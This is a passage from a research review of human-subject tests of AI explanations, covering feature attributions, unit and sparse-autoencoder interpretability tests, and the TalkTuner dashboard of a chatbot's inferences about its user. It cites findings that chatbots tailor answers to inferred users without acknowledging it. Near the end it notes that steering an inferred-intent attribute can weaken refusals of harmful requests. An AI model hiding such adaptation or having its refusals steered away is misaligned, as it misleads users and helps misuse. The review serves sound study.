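The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT, using BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews. The word lists gave the 20 strongest signs of a genuine review and the 20 strongest of a fake one. People who had studied these lists later flipped BERT's prediction on 32% of reviews without highlights, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanation. LIME and Integrated Gradients gave no significant advantage once the highlights were removed.

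Seeing the linear classifier's word weights raised the drop from 8.0 to 21.3 points while the weights were visible, but only from 5.9 to 8.9 points afterwards. Arora and colleagues call the second difference significant, although their interval for it, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

The most useful explanation of BERT came from an imitation trained only on BERT's predictions. Anyone who can query a model can build such an imitation without access to the model's internals. Integrated Gradients, which does require calculations through the network, helped people only while they could see its highlights. That help still matters in practice, because real users would normally keep the highlights visible. In an editing task, the highlights also can't leak the model's answer, because it is already on the screen. Removing the highlights tests what people have learned, which is more than many uses of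 a tool would require.

### Knowing when to trust a model

Understanding should also help people choose between models. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) had 796 crowd workers compare two models that estimated Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Workers saw a bar chart of each model's most important features and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in real use. The New York model was always the right choice because the researchers scored both models on New York listings. Some workers saw the weights of a ridge or lasso linear model, others saw SHAP scores, and a placebo group saw bars of random length.

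Overall, the placebo group, who saw random bars, chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for ridge, 54.2% for lasso and 61.6% for SHAP. When the models used eight extra features, many of them yes-or-no categories, workers scored 69.5% with SHAP, 60.2% with random bars and 46.7% with ridge. The screen also showed each model's error on the listing, and in six of those ten comparisons the better model had the smaller error. Workers who always picked the model with the smaller error would have scored 60%, which probably explains the placebo result. SHAP's advantage in this condition was almost 20 points over guessing, but only about 9 over the placebo. Dinu and colleagues had no group without bars, so they can't tell whether ridge's weights were worse than showing nothing.

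More often people have one model and must decide whether to believe its latest answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of this kind in *HIVE*, each with 50 crowd workers. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was right. Two of the explanation methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training pictures.

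| Explanation | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, and Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even when the model is mistaken. The design doesn't quite support that conclusion, because no group judged predictions without explanations, and crowd workers may lean towards "correct" whatever they see. The small difference between the two columns is a firmer result. With Grad-CAM, people believed right predictions only five percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the heatmap gave them little help in deciding when to overrule the model.

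In a second task, people saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so a habit of agreeing with the model couldn't help them. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the studies hid the activation values that prototype models rely on and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. These problems may have understated what ProtoPNet and ProtoTree can do, but they don't affect the Grad-CAM results. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6 to 11 points more accurate.

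Even people who understand a model well may fail to overrule it. For example, the people who saw the apartment formula's coefficients had enough information to see why the odd apartment was overpriced, because the two-feature formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and found the same problem in the second, where prices were a tenth as high. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two coefficients followed the formula no more closely than others followed a hidden eight-feature version, although copying the two-feature formula exactly would have improved their estimates.

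In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the formula, and seeing the coefficients no longer did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about an apartment were more likely to notice its odd layout. If so, a tool could reduce the problem by having users make their own judgement first.

### What an explanation has to add

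How well people can predict a model seems to depend more on how many things they have to keep in mind than on how many layers the model has. Grad-CAM helped people predict the husky classifier, a deep network that followed a simple rule. Arora's linear classifier had no hidden layers, but it had a separate weight for each word in its vocabulary, and seeing those weights did not improve anyone's guesses. In the apartment experiments, two visible coefficients made the formula much easier to predict, while people who saw all eight did worst.

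The kind of data may matter for a similar reason. Every census record has the same columns, so a lesson about education or age applies to the next record, while a lesson about the word "bittersweet" applies only to reviews that contain it. This would explain why LIME helped with census records and not with film reviews, and why lists of words that matter across thousands of hotel reviews worked better than highlights on single reviews. None of these studies tested the idea directly, for instance by comparing people given lessons that apply to later cases with people given lessons that don't.

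The explanation must also supply something that people would otherwise miss. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a mathematical version of this point for decisions such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. Let X be the information about the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation, and let R be the best average score that an ideal decision-maker can get from the information listed. Since a computer calculates Z from X and Ŷ, it can't contain any information about the patient that they lack, so

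R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An explanation can therefore improve decisions only if people are not making full use of the information they already have. Guo and colleagues recommend first checking how much decisions could improve. In their chest X-ray example, an ideal user of the patient data would score about 25% more than someone who ignored it, which leaves room for an explanation to help. If the gap were tiny, even a perfect explanation would appear useless.

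The proof assumes an ideal decision-maker who already knows how cases, predictions and outcomes are related. Someone who has seen 16 examples doesn't know this, so they can learn something new about the model from an explanation. The proof therefore gives more reason to doubt that explanations improve decisions than to doubt that they help people predict the model. But explanations don't always help people who lack this knowledge. Few crowd workers know how a network separates kit foxes from red foxes, and the maps did not show this in a form they could use.

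The evidence on decisions is consistent with the theory so far. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations. It found no significant improvement from the explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding explanations of single predictions to a plain confidence score had no significant benefit.

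*Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who had received AI advice with explanations. Among expert dermatologists, advice with explanations was no better than advice alone. Combining human and AI judgements that were collected separately beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse only in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right just 51% of the time and so had little to contribute. Explanations can also make people too trusting. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who felt they understood and trusted the system more also tended to over-rely on it.

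Recent simulatability research has largely shifted to explanations that language models write for their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests these explanations with Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design, using both people and language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares self-written explanations with attributions put into words, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the self-written explanations are much more useful for predicting how a model will respond to an edited input.

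Language models are cheaper to test than people, but they can ignore the explanation and work out the answer from the input. A language model that does this will score about the same with a good explanation, a placebo or none, even if the good one would be useful to a person.

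## Can people tell what a single unit inside a network responds to?

The experiments described so far tested whether people understood a whole model. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's computations through its parts, often starts with a single unit. In many image networks, a unit is a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. Averaging the filter's outputs over all positions gives one activation per picture. Researchers look at the pictures that activate the unit most, and if these all show dogs' faces, they may call the unit a dog-face detector. Forced-choice experiments test whether people who have seen such pictures can tell which new ones will activate the unit.

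### Choosing between two pictures

In the standard version of the task, a participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The network's activations determine the correct answer, so the task measures performance. Participants don't need to know what a unit is.

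*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this test to compare ordinary photographs with synthetic feature visualisations as reference images for GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier. A program makes each visualisation by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. In theory, synthetic images should be more precise. Photographs that activate a feather detector will mostly show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and sky, while a synthetic image could show feathers alone.

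The photographs helped more than the synthetic images. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and were close to chance with no references. In a second experiment, 23 people using the same layout scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Participants were also more confident with photographs and, when they were right, answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. People who knew this type of network did no better than lay people, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

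The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the two test pictures were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural pictures, which is a fair reason to prefer showing them photographs. But participants may have been matching pictures that looked alike without working out what the unit detects. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how they had done it.

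### Covering part of a picture

A harder question is which part of a picture causes the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell, using photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit. Participants saw two copies of each photograph. In one, a plain square covered the spot where it reduced the activation most. In the other, the square covered the spot where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and not to whole dogs, should choose the copy with the eyes showing.

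The researchers assigned crowd workers to five groups and analysed 50 from each. Workers scored 60% without reference images and 67% with synthetic ones. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored 66% to 67%. All four groups with reference images did better than the group without them, but no kind of image was clearly better than the others, even though this task should have suited synthetic images best.

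The synthetic images raised accuracy by only about seven points over the 60% scored by the group without references. That group was needed because, compared with chance alone, the images would have appeared to add 17 points. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored about 63% by assuming that it responds to the main object and always choosing the copy that hid less of that object. The task may also have been too hard to reveal everything people had learned, since the square had a fixed size and the two copies sometimes differed little in activation. Even two of the researchers, who knew the design, scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

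### Newer networks and less extreme pictures

GoogLeNet is small and old, so its units might be unusually hard or easy to read. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the original two-picture test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit under each kind of display.

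With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy at classifying images varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, but the units in more accurate networks were not easier to interpret. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers tried both.

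The 80% accuracy applies only to the easiest version of the task, in which the new photographs came from the two ends of the unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers also tested photographs at the 99th percentile, which activate a unit more strongly than 99% of pictures do, paired with similarly weak ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Most pictures that a network processes are far less extreme than these, so a person who can recognise the pictures that activate a unit most strongly may have little idea how it responds to ordinary ones.

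### Right answers without understanding the unit

Participants can also sometimes answer correctly using only the reference images that activate a unit weakly. If those images all show corn and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), using two networks from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which show almost nothing about what it responds to. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

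The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 and 26 points, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the two networks reverses. That conclusion depends on the correction method, because as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the results are 58% and 57%, nearly a tie. With either method, the shortcut explains only part of people's success, but it is large enough to matter when networks differ by a few points.

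An automated substitute for the participants gives another hint about how people do the task. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program. For each new photograph q, it calculates

d(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references.

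The program favours the photograph with the higher d. For example, it favours a photograph with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, whose d is 0.3, over one with similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, whose d is −0.1. A sigmoid turns the difference between the two d values into a probability of choosing correctly, and a unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs.

These scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Because the human scores were noisy, even a perfect substitute would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to choose the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the units the program rated easy and worst on those it rated hard. This result validates the program much more strongly than a correlation with old data alone.

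But the program only compares pictures, and all it has to go on is which pictures are in which set. It still predicts human scores about as well as the noise allows. People may be doing much the same thing, in which case the test mainly measures the similarity between the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. The similarity measure reflects what pictures show as well as their colours and textures, so comparing them can still involve recognising a concept.

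The researchers also used the program to compare 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. When they trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through the data, its average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell as the network became better at classifying images. The researchers suggest that units early in training detect simple colours and shapes, which are easy to recognise, and that more complex detectors later replace them.

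An untrained network is therefore a useful comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common automatic scores can't tell trained networks from untrained ones. For this reason, the picture-matching test with human participants in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes an untrained network among its comparisons.

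### Tests on sparse autoencoder features

One possible reason for the modest results is that a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these into features that each stand for one thing. In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues tested SAE features from six vision transformers and removed the forced choice. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture, while others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

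In the table, a click score of 50 means a spot with average activation, and 100 means the most active spot. Agreement measures how similarly different people described the same feature, and higher values mean closer matches.

| Model | What it learned from | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
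| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could usually locate the features, and they did best with ViT-B. But the occlusion test suggests that people would score above 50 without any explanation if they always clicked on the main object. The researchers also chose the features that mattered most for sorting pictures into ImageNet's classes, which may favour the two models that learned from labels.

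People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for these features. This is a problem for studies that only ask people whether a feature makes sense. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 students answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable.

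*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used an intruder test on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. People saw five short passages with some words highlighted and tried to pick the one that didn't activate the same feature as the other four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% on passages that activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The test covered the full range of activation strengths, unlike the easiest picture test, so it gives a better idea of whether people can recognise a weakly active feature.

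However, the human judges were the researchers, who knew how the test worked and had more experience with SAEs than most users would. The model is also tiny by current standards. The test compared SAE features only with one another, so it doesn't show that they are easier to recognise than the network's original units. In an exploratory analysis of image networks, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used their program to compare original units with two kinds of SAE feature and found no systematic difference.

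Paulo and Belrose also gave the intruder test to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 56 features correlated with the human scores at 0.85. On a set of 40 features, two human judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. A language model is therefore a promising substitute for human judges in ranking features, but results from two expert judges are weak evidence that it matches people in general.

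Automated judges can also use cues unrelated to a feature's meaning. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an intruder test on a model that predicts protein structure. The judge was right 48% of the time when the intruder had a different number of highlighted positions from every other example, and 32% of the time otherwise. Paulo and Belrose roughly matched the number of highlights but placed those in the intruder at random. Real activations sometimes fall on neighbouring words, so scattered highlights could have revealed the intruder to both people and language models.

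Measures that don't require human participants don't show whether people can tell what a feature responds to, either. Researchers often judge vision SAEs by how few features are active at once or how accurately the SAE rebuilds the original activations. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard measures did not correlate with one another or with a score based on how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a written description of it.

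### From one unit to the whole network

The forced-choice test isolates one step in understanding a network, which is using examples of a unit's activity to guess correctly how it responds to new inputs. People asked to predict a classifier's output can often succeed by naming the object themselves, a problem this test avoids. But the experimenter chooses the unit, so participants never have to find the relevant one among thousands. They also don't learn how the unit interacts with other units or whether it affects the network's answer, so someone could score 100% on a dog-face detector without knowing whether the network uses it to recognise dogs.

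In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. Language models judged both qualities. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two qualities were unrelated. The researchers then kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. These steered much better, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. No people took part, so the study can't show how well users would steer with these features. Still, it is a reason to test steering tools directly, even when people find the labels on the controls easy to understand.

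## Does showing a chatbot's inferences about its user help that user?

A display of a chatbot's guesses about its user avoids much of the difficulty of labelling single units and SAE features, because anyone can read a label such as "older adult" or "low income". Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard next to the chat window that shows the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as inferred from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. The readings change as the conversation goes on, and in the full version users can also set a value and see how the replies change.

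The argument for showing users a chatbot's inferences about them is that the chatbot adapts its answers to those inferences, and users rarely find out. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites evidence from Chen and colleagues that users the model infers are men get longer and more detailed answers than users it infers are women. The paper also cites work in which models' replies did not acknowledge adapting their answers when researchers asked. If so, users can't rely on asking the chatbot whether it adapts its answers to them.

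### Reading one direction and moving another

To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat generate conversations by playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The probes sort users into four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status.

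TalkTuner uses two kinds of probe for each attribute, one to read it and one to control it. To read the user's age, for example, it adds the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation and applies the reading probe to the activation at the end of that sentence. The control probe is trained on activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies. TalkTuner uses the control probe's weights as a steering vector and adds this vector at strength 8 in every layer from 20 to 29, so the effects accumulate across the ten layers.

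GPT-4 judged whether the replies changed as intended, and the success rate was between 0.93 and 1.00, depending on the attribute. The controls clearly change the replies, but it is less clear whether they change them in the way a user would want. GPT-4 had to decide what a reply meant for a woman or a poorer person looks like, and replies that follow stereotypes are the easiest to recognise.

Chen and colleagues used separate probes for reading and control because the reading probes were slightly more accurate, while the control probes were better at changing replies. Their project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, plots both probes for one attribute as separate lines through the same activations. The dashboard's controls therefore push the model along a different direction from the one used for the display. The display also depends on a sentence that is absent when the chatbot writes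 its answer.

Suppose the dashboard puts "low socioeconomic status" at 80% and the chatbot recommends a hostel. The word "cheap" in the user's question could have produced both, so the inferred status may not have caused the recommendation. If the user then sets the status to high and gets a luxury hotel, the control evidently works, but this doesn't show that the 80% reading led to the hostel. The control moved the model in a different direction and perhaps further than any real conversation would. In the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a large change in a probe's reading came with little change in the model's answers, and the same could be true of TalkTuner's readings.

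### What word counts can do

High accuracy on the training conversations doesn't show whether the model has a picture of its user either. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) gave the same task to a classifier that had no access to the model and only counted words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the conversation. The table gives the percentage of conversations each method sorted correctly.

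| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Word and letter counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

Every reading probe scores within the 95% confidence interval for the word counter, and every control probe scores slightly below the word counter. This is because the two language models wrote the conversations to reveal an attribute, so the wording indicates it. The simulated user's messages alone predict it as accurately as the whole conversation does. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Some of what it had learned was evidently specific to how GPT-3.5 role-plays.

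Garg concludes that the probe accuracies cannot establish or rule out an internal user model. The steering results are better evidence that something in the activations affects the replies, but they concern the control direction, not the numbers on the display. A program that counted words might have produced numbers about as accurate for these conversations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues make a related complaint that the attributes in Chen's data appear mostly through stereotypes, so the effect of the stereotypes can't be isolated. They instead wrote 14,000 conversations from templates to control both what users said about themselves and what they talked about. A user might open by stating a gender or giving a neutral greeting, then discuss foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. They probed Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with the same unfinished sentence as TalkTuner.

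All three models kept much of what users had said about themselves when later topics were neutral, though the accuracy of OLMo's age probe fell to 67% by the last round. Stereotyped topics could override what users had said. In one example, a man told Gemma his gender and then discussed clothing design, and the model began to treat him as a woman. Adding the probe's weights to the activations moved the model back towards the stated identity.

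No users took part in that experiment, but it describes the situation in which a dashboard like TalkTuner would be most useful. A user who has already typed "I am a man" has no reason to suspect that the chatbot has dropped the information. A display could reveal the problem, and a control might fix it where typing the information had failed.

### What the 19 participants did

Chen and colleagues had 19 people use three interfaces: an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot with a dashboard they could only look at, and the chatbot with a dashboard they could also change. Participants asked for advice in three tasks, one of which involved planning a trip.

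The clearest measured result is that, after six turns of conversation, 78% of the display's inferences matched what participants said about themselves. Averaged over all turns, including early ones when the chatbot had little information about the user, the figure was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

The 78% is hard to judge because most participants were highly educated. In a group of only college-educated adults, a display that always showed "adult" and "college" and picked gender and socioeconomic status at random would be right about 71% of the time across the four attributes. The gap between men and women could matter a good deal if it holds up, because the display would be less accurate for women and they would have more to correct. But with so few participants, two or three unusual conversations could account for much of the gap.

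Scoring a dashboard by whether it is right about the user is also ambiguous, because its stated purpose is to show how the chatbot represents that user. If the chatbot has mistaken a woman for a man, a faithful display shows "male", and the score counts this as an error. The low figure for women may therefore mean that the probes decoded the model's representation incorrectly, or that the model misidentified women and the probes reported this correctly. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two problems, which need different fixes.

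In either case, the percentages measure the probes. They don't measure whether anybody understood the chatbot better or got better advice.

### What they said

All the evidence on whether users benefit is self-reported. Participants liked seeing the chatbot's inferences, were willing to use a chatbot with the dashboard, and felt more in control with it. Some were uncomfortable that the chatbot made inferences about them at all, and some worried about their privacy.

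The study also covered trust, but changes in trust are hard to interpret for this kind of tool. Someone who discovers that a chatbot gives poorer users worse advice has good reason to trust it less. A rise in trust would therefore not show by itself that the dashboard helped, and a fall might mean that it did. Interpreting either change would require knowing whether the chatbot's replies deserved trust.

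Participants' discoveries are more persuasive than their ratings. In the best-known case, the chatbot planned a shorter trip to the Maldives when the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, although nobody had asked for a shorter trip. A person using the ordinary chatbot would see only one itinerary and have nothing to compare it with. The control let a participant without technical tools notice that the trip's length depended on the user's presumed status.

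One itinerary is still weak evidence about the chatbot. Replies can vary between attempts, so the length of the trip might have changed anyway, and it would take repeated attempts at each setting to find out. The comparison also shows the effect of the steering vector, which may differ from what happens when the chatbot infers during an ordinary conversation that a user is poor. Someone might also find the same bias without the dashboard by adding "I don't have much money" to one of two otherwise identical requests. The study didn't count how many biases people found with and without the dashboard, so we can't tell how much the dashboard helped.

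The lack of a prompting baseline weakens the finding on users' reported sense of control in the same way. Participants could tell any of the three chatbots who they were, but the study never gave them a defined goal, such as planning a ten-day trip on a small budget, and compared typing that request with using the dashboard. The study also had no scored test of understanding, such as asking people to predict how a reply would change with a different age setting. Bo and colleagues, by contrast, recorded their participants' preferences as numbers that could be compared with the replies. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes TalkTuner's gains as subjective reports, and it reports a randomised, scored experiment on a display of the chatbot's own traits.

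Carry-over is a particular problem here because each participant used all three interfaces. When people who start with the dashboard reach the ordinary chatbot, they already know that it is guessing their income. Typical users don't know this, so these participants' responses to the ordinary chatbot are not a valid baseline.

Chen and colleagues reply to criticism of this kind that TalkTuner is a design probe, which in design research means an object given to people to draw out reactions and ideas, not to measure an effect. This defence is fair, because nobody knew before the study whether the public would find such a dashboard baffling, frightening or dull, and 19 long sessions are a sensible way to find out. Participants also suggested improvements that a multiple-choice test would never have elicited. But the defence supports only exploratory conclusions, such as that people want the dashboard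 and discover things with it. It doesn't support a claim that the dashboard makes users better at understanding or directing a chatbot.

### Reactions when the inferences come from text

The mixture of interest and unease doesn't seem to depend on activations. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to list inferences about a person from their exported ChatGPT history, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the results for their own histories. Each then rated about 12 inferences, giving 215 ratings in total. Participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool supplied the other half by picking those it scored as most sensitive among the rest.

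Participants' comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5. On the questionnaire about feelings, "interested" averaged 4.33 and "upset" 1.67. Yet 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference at 2 or lower. The 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74 for comfort, while 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17. Calling an inference intrusive is nearly the same as calling it uncomfortable, so the difference between the surprising and unsurprising ones is more informative. Fifteen participants were troubled by how the system could have known something. One said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

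A dashboard that updates after every message might reduce that kind of shock, because users could see which remark led to the inference. It might instead shock them in the middle of a conversation about something else. Neither study tested the effect of timing.

People called 77% of the inferences accurate. This figure isn't directly comparable to TalkTuner's 78%, because TalkTuner's attributes have answers that participants could state before they saw the display. An inference that someone perseveres under strain has no such answer, and many people would accept it about themselves. Participants also rated 15 inferences as both accurate and uncomfortable, including one that touched on gender identity and some about unpublished research.

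Monteiro and colleagues also asked who should be allowed to use each inference, which helps clarify the privacy worries that TalkTuner's users raised. Comfort averaged 3.75 for the company running the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. A dashboard that lets people correct an inference doesn't address the worry about who receives it. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were frequent users who rated themselves as familiar with AI, so more anxious people may have stayed away.

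Other systems show users a written profile. The research assistant in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) lets people view, switch off and edit what it has inferred about them. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked with a chatbot for a month before the researchers revealed the profile and conversational goals it had kept. Because these profiles are ordinary text, users can correct them in words and the system can pass the corrected version back to the model. The profiles don't show inferences that the model makes while reading a message but doesn't write down. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studied the effects of personalised chatbots over time, excluded those unwritten inferences by instructing its models not to speculate about users, and leaves their effect on users to future research.

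An existing task could measure what a dashboard like TalkTuner ought to teach. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people to estimate which of eight private attributes a language model could infer from harmless-looking texts, and whether they could rewrite the texts to prevent it. Monteiro and colleagues report that people struggled to anticipate the inferences. An experimenter could let one group practise with a dashboard and another with an ordinary chatbot, then take both tools away and compare the groups' estimates. This would test whether seeing the inferences improves people's understanding, which none of the studies of displayed inferences described here has done.

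### Newer user models

Research since TalkTuner has gone further on the probes than on the people. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, deal directly with the split between reading and control. Their method takes these steps:

1. After a conversation, the researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability of each answer.
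2. A small trainable map A compresses the activation at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. A second copy of the same model sees only the questions. Another map, B, adds the compressed vector to its activation, which becomes h + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

The second copy never receives the conversation, so any information it has about the user must have come through v. A dashboard could read the 128 numbers for its display and change them through its controls.

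Holmov and colleagues trained this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B for 13 user attributes, including demographics, interaction style and trust in AI. They measured how often steering changed the model's multiple-choice answer about the user to the intended one. On Llama, steering through v succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the original activations and 13% for a random vector. The advantage over steering the original activations was smaller on OLMo (23 percentage points) and Qwen (13 points).

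But the same interventions also changed the model's answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. Someone who raises the income setting may also change the model's inference about their education or gender. A dashboard showing every attribute could at least reveal this side effect, which a lone income slider would hide.

The study also gives reason to doubt readings from probes trained on artificial text. Probes trained on greetings that announced an attribute scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar greetings, where 1 is perfect, but 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that same kind of text. The comparison favours the second group, because Holmov and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of text. TalkTuner's training conversations were also richer than one-line greetings. Still, a probe's score on simulated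 users is a poor guide to how well it will work on real ones.

The labels in this method are the model's own answers, because the aim is to capture the model's inferences, whether or not they are correct. That suits a dashboard meant to show those inferences. For display alone, though, it might be enough to put the same multiple-choice questions to the model in the background and show the answers, without reading activations. Open questions may produce a refusal or an evasive answer, but the multiple-choice format compares the probabilities of the option letters, so it always yields a reading. The reason to use the compressed vector is that it makes the controls possible, and nobody has yet given users those controls.

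Some of the new attributes would be risky to let users control. When Holmov and colleagues changed the model's inference about the user's intentions, its tendency to refuse the same harmful request changed too. A dashboard that let people correct this inference would help a nurse mistaken for a poisoner, but a poisoner could also use it to make the chatbot less likely to refuse.

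## Do displays of internal activity help non-specialists anticipate or understand a language model?

TalkTuner shows people what a chatbot infers about them. Other tools show the chatbot's own tendencies, or the steps by which a model arrives at its next word. Researchers have tested several of these tools on members of the public, using randomly assigned comparison groups, and in most cases scored how well participants did. People liked the displays, but there is little evidence so far that the displays helped them understand or predict a model better.

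### Turning a system prompt into a chart

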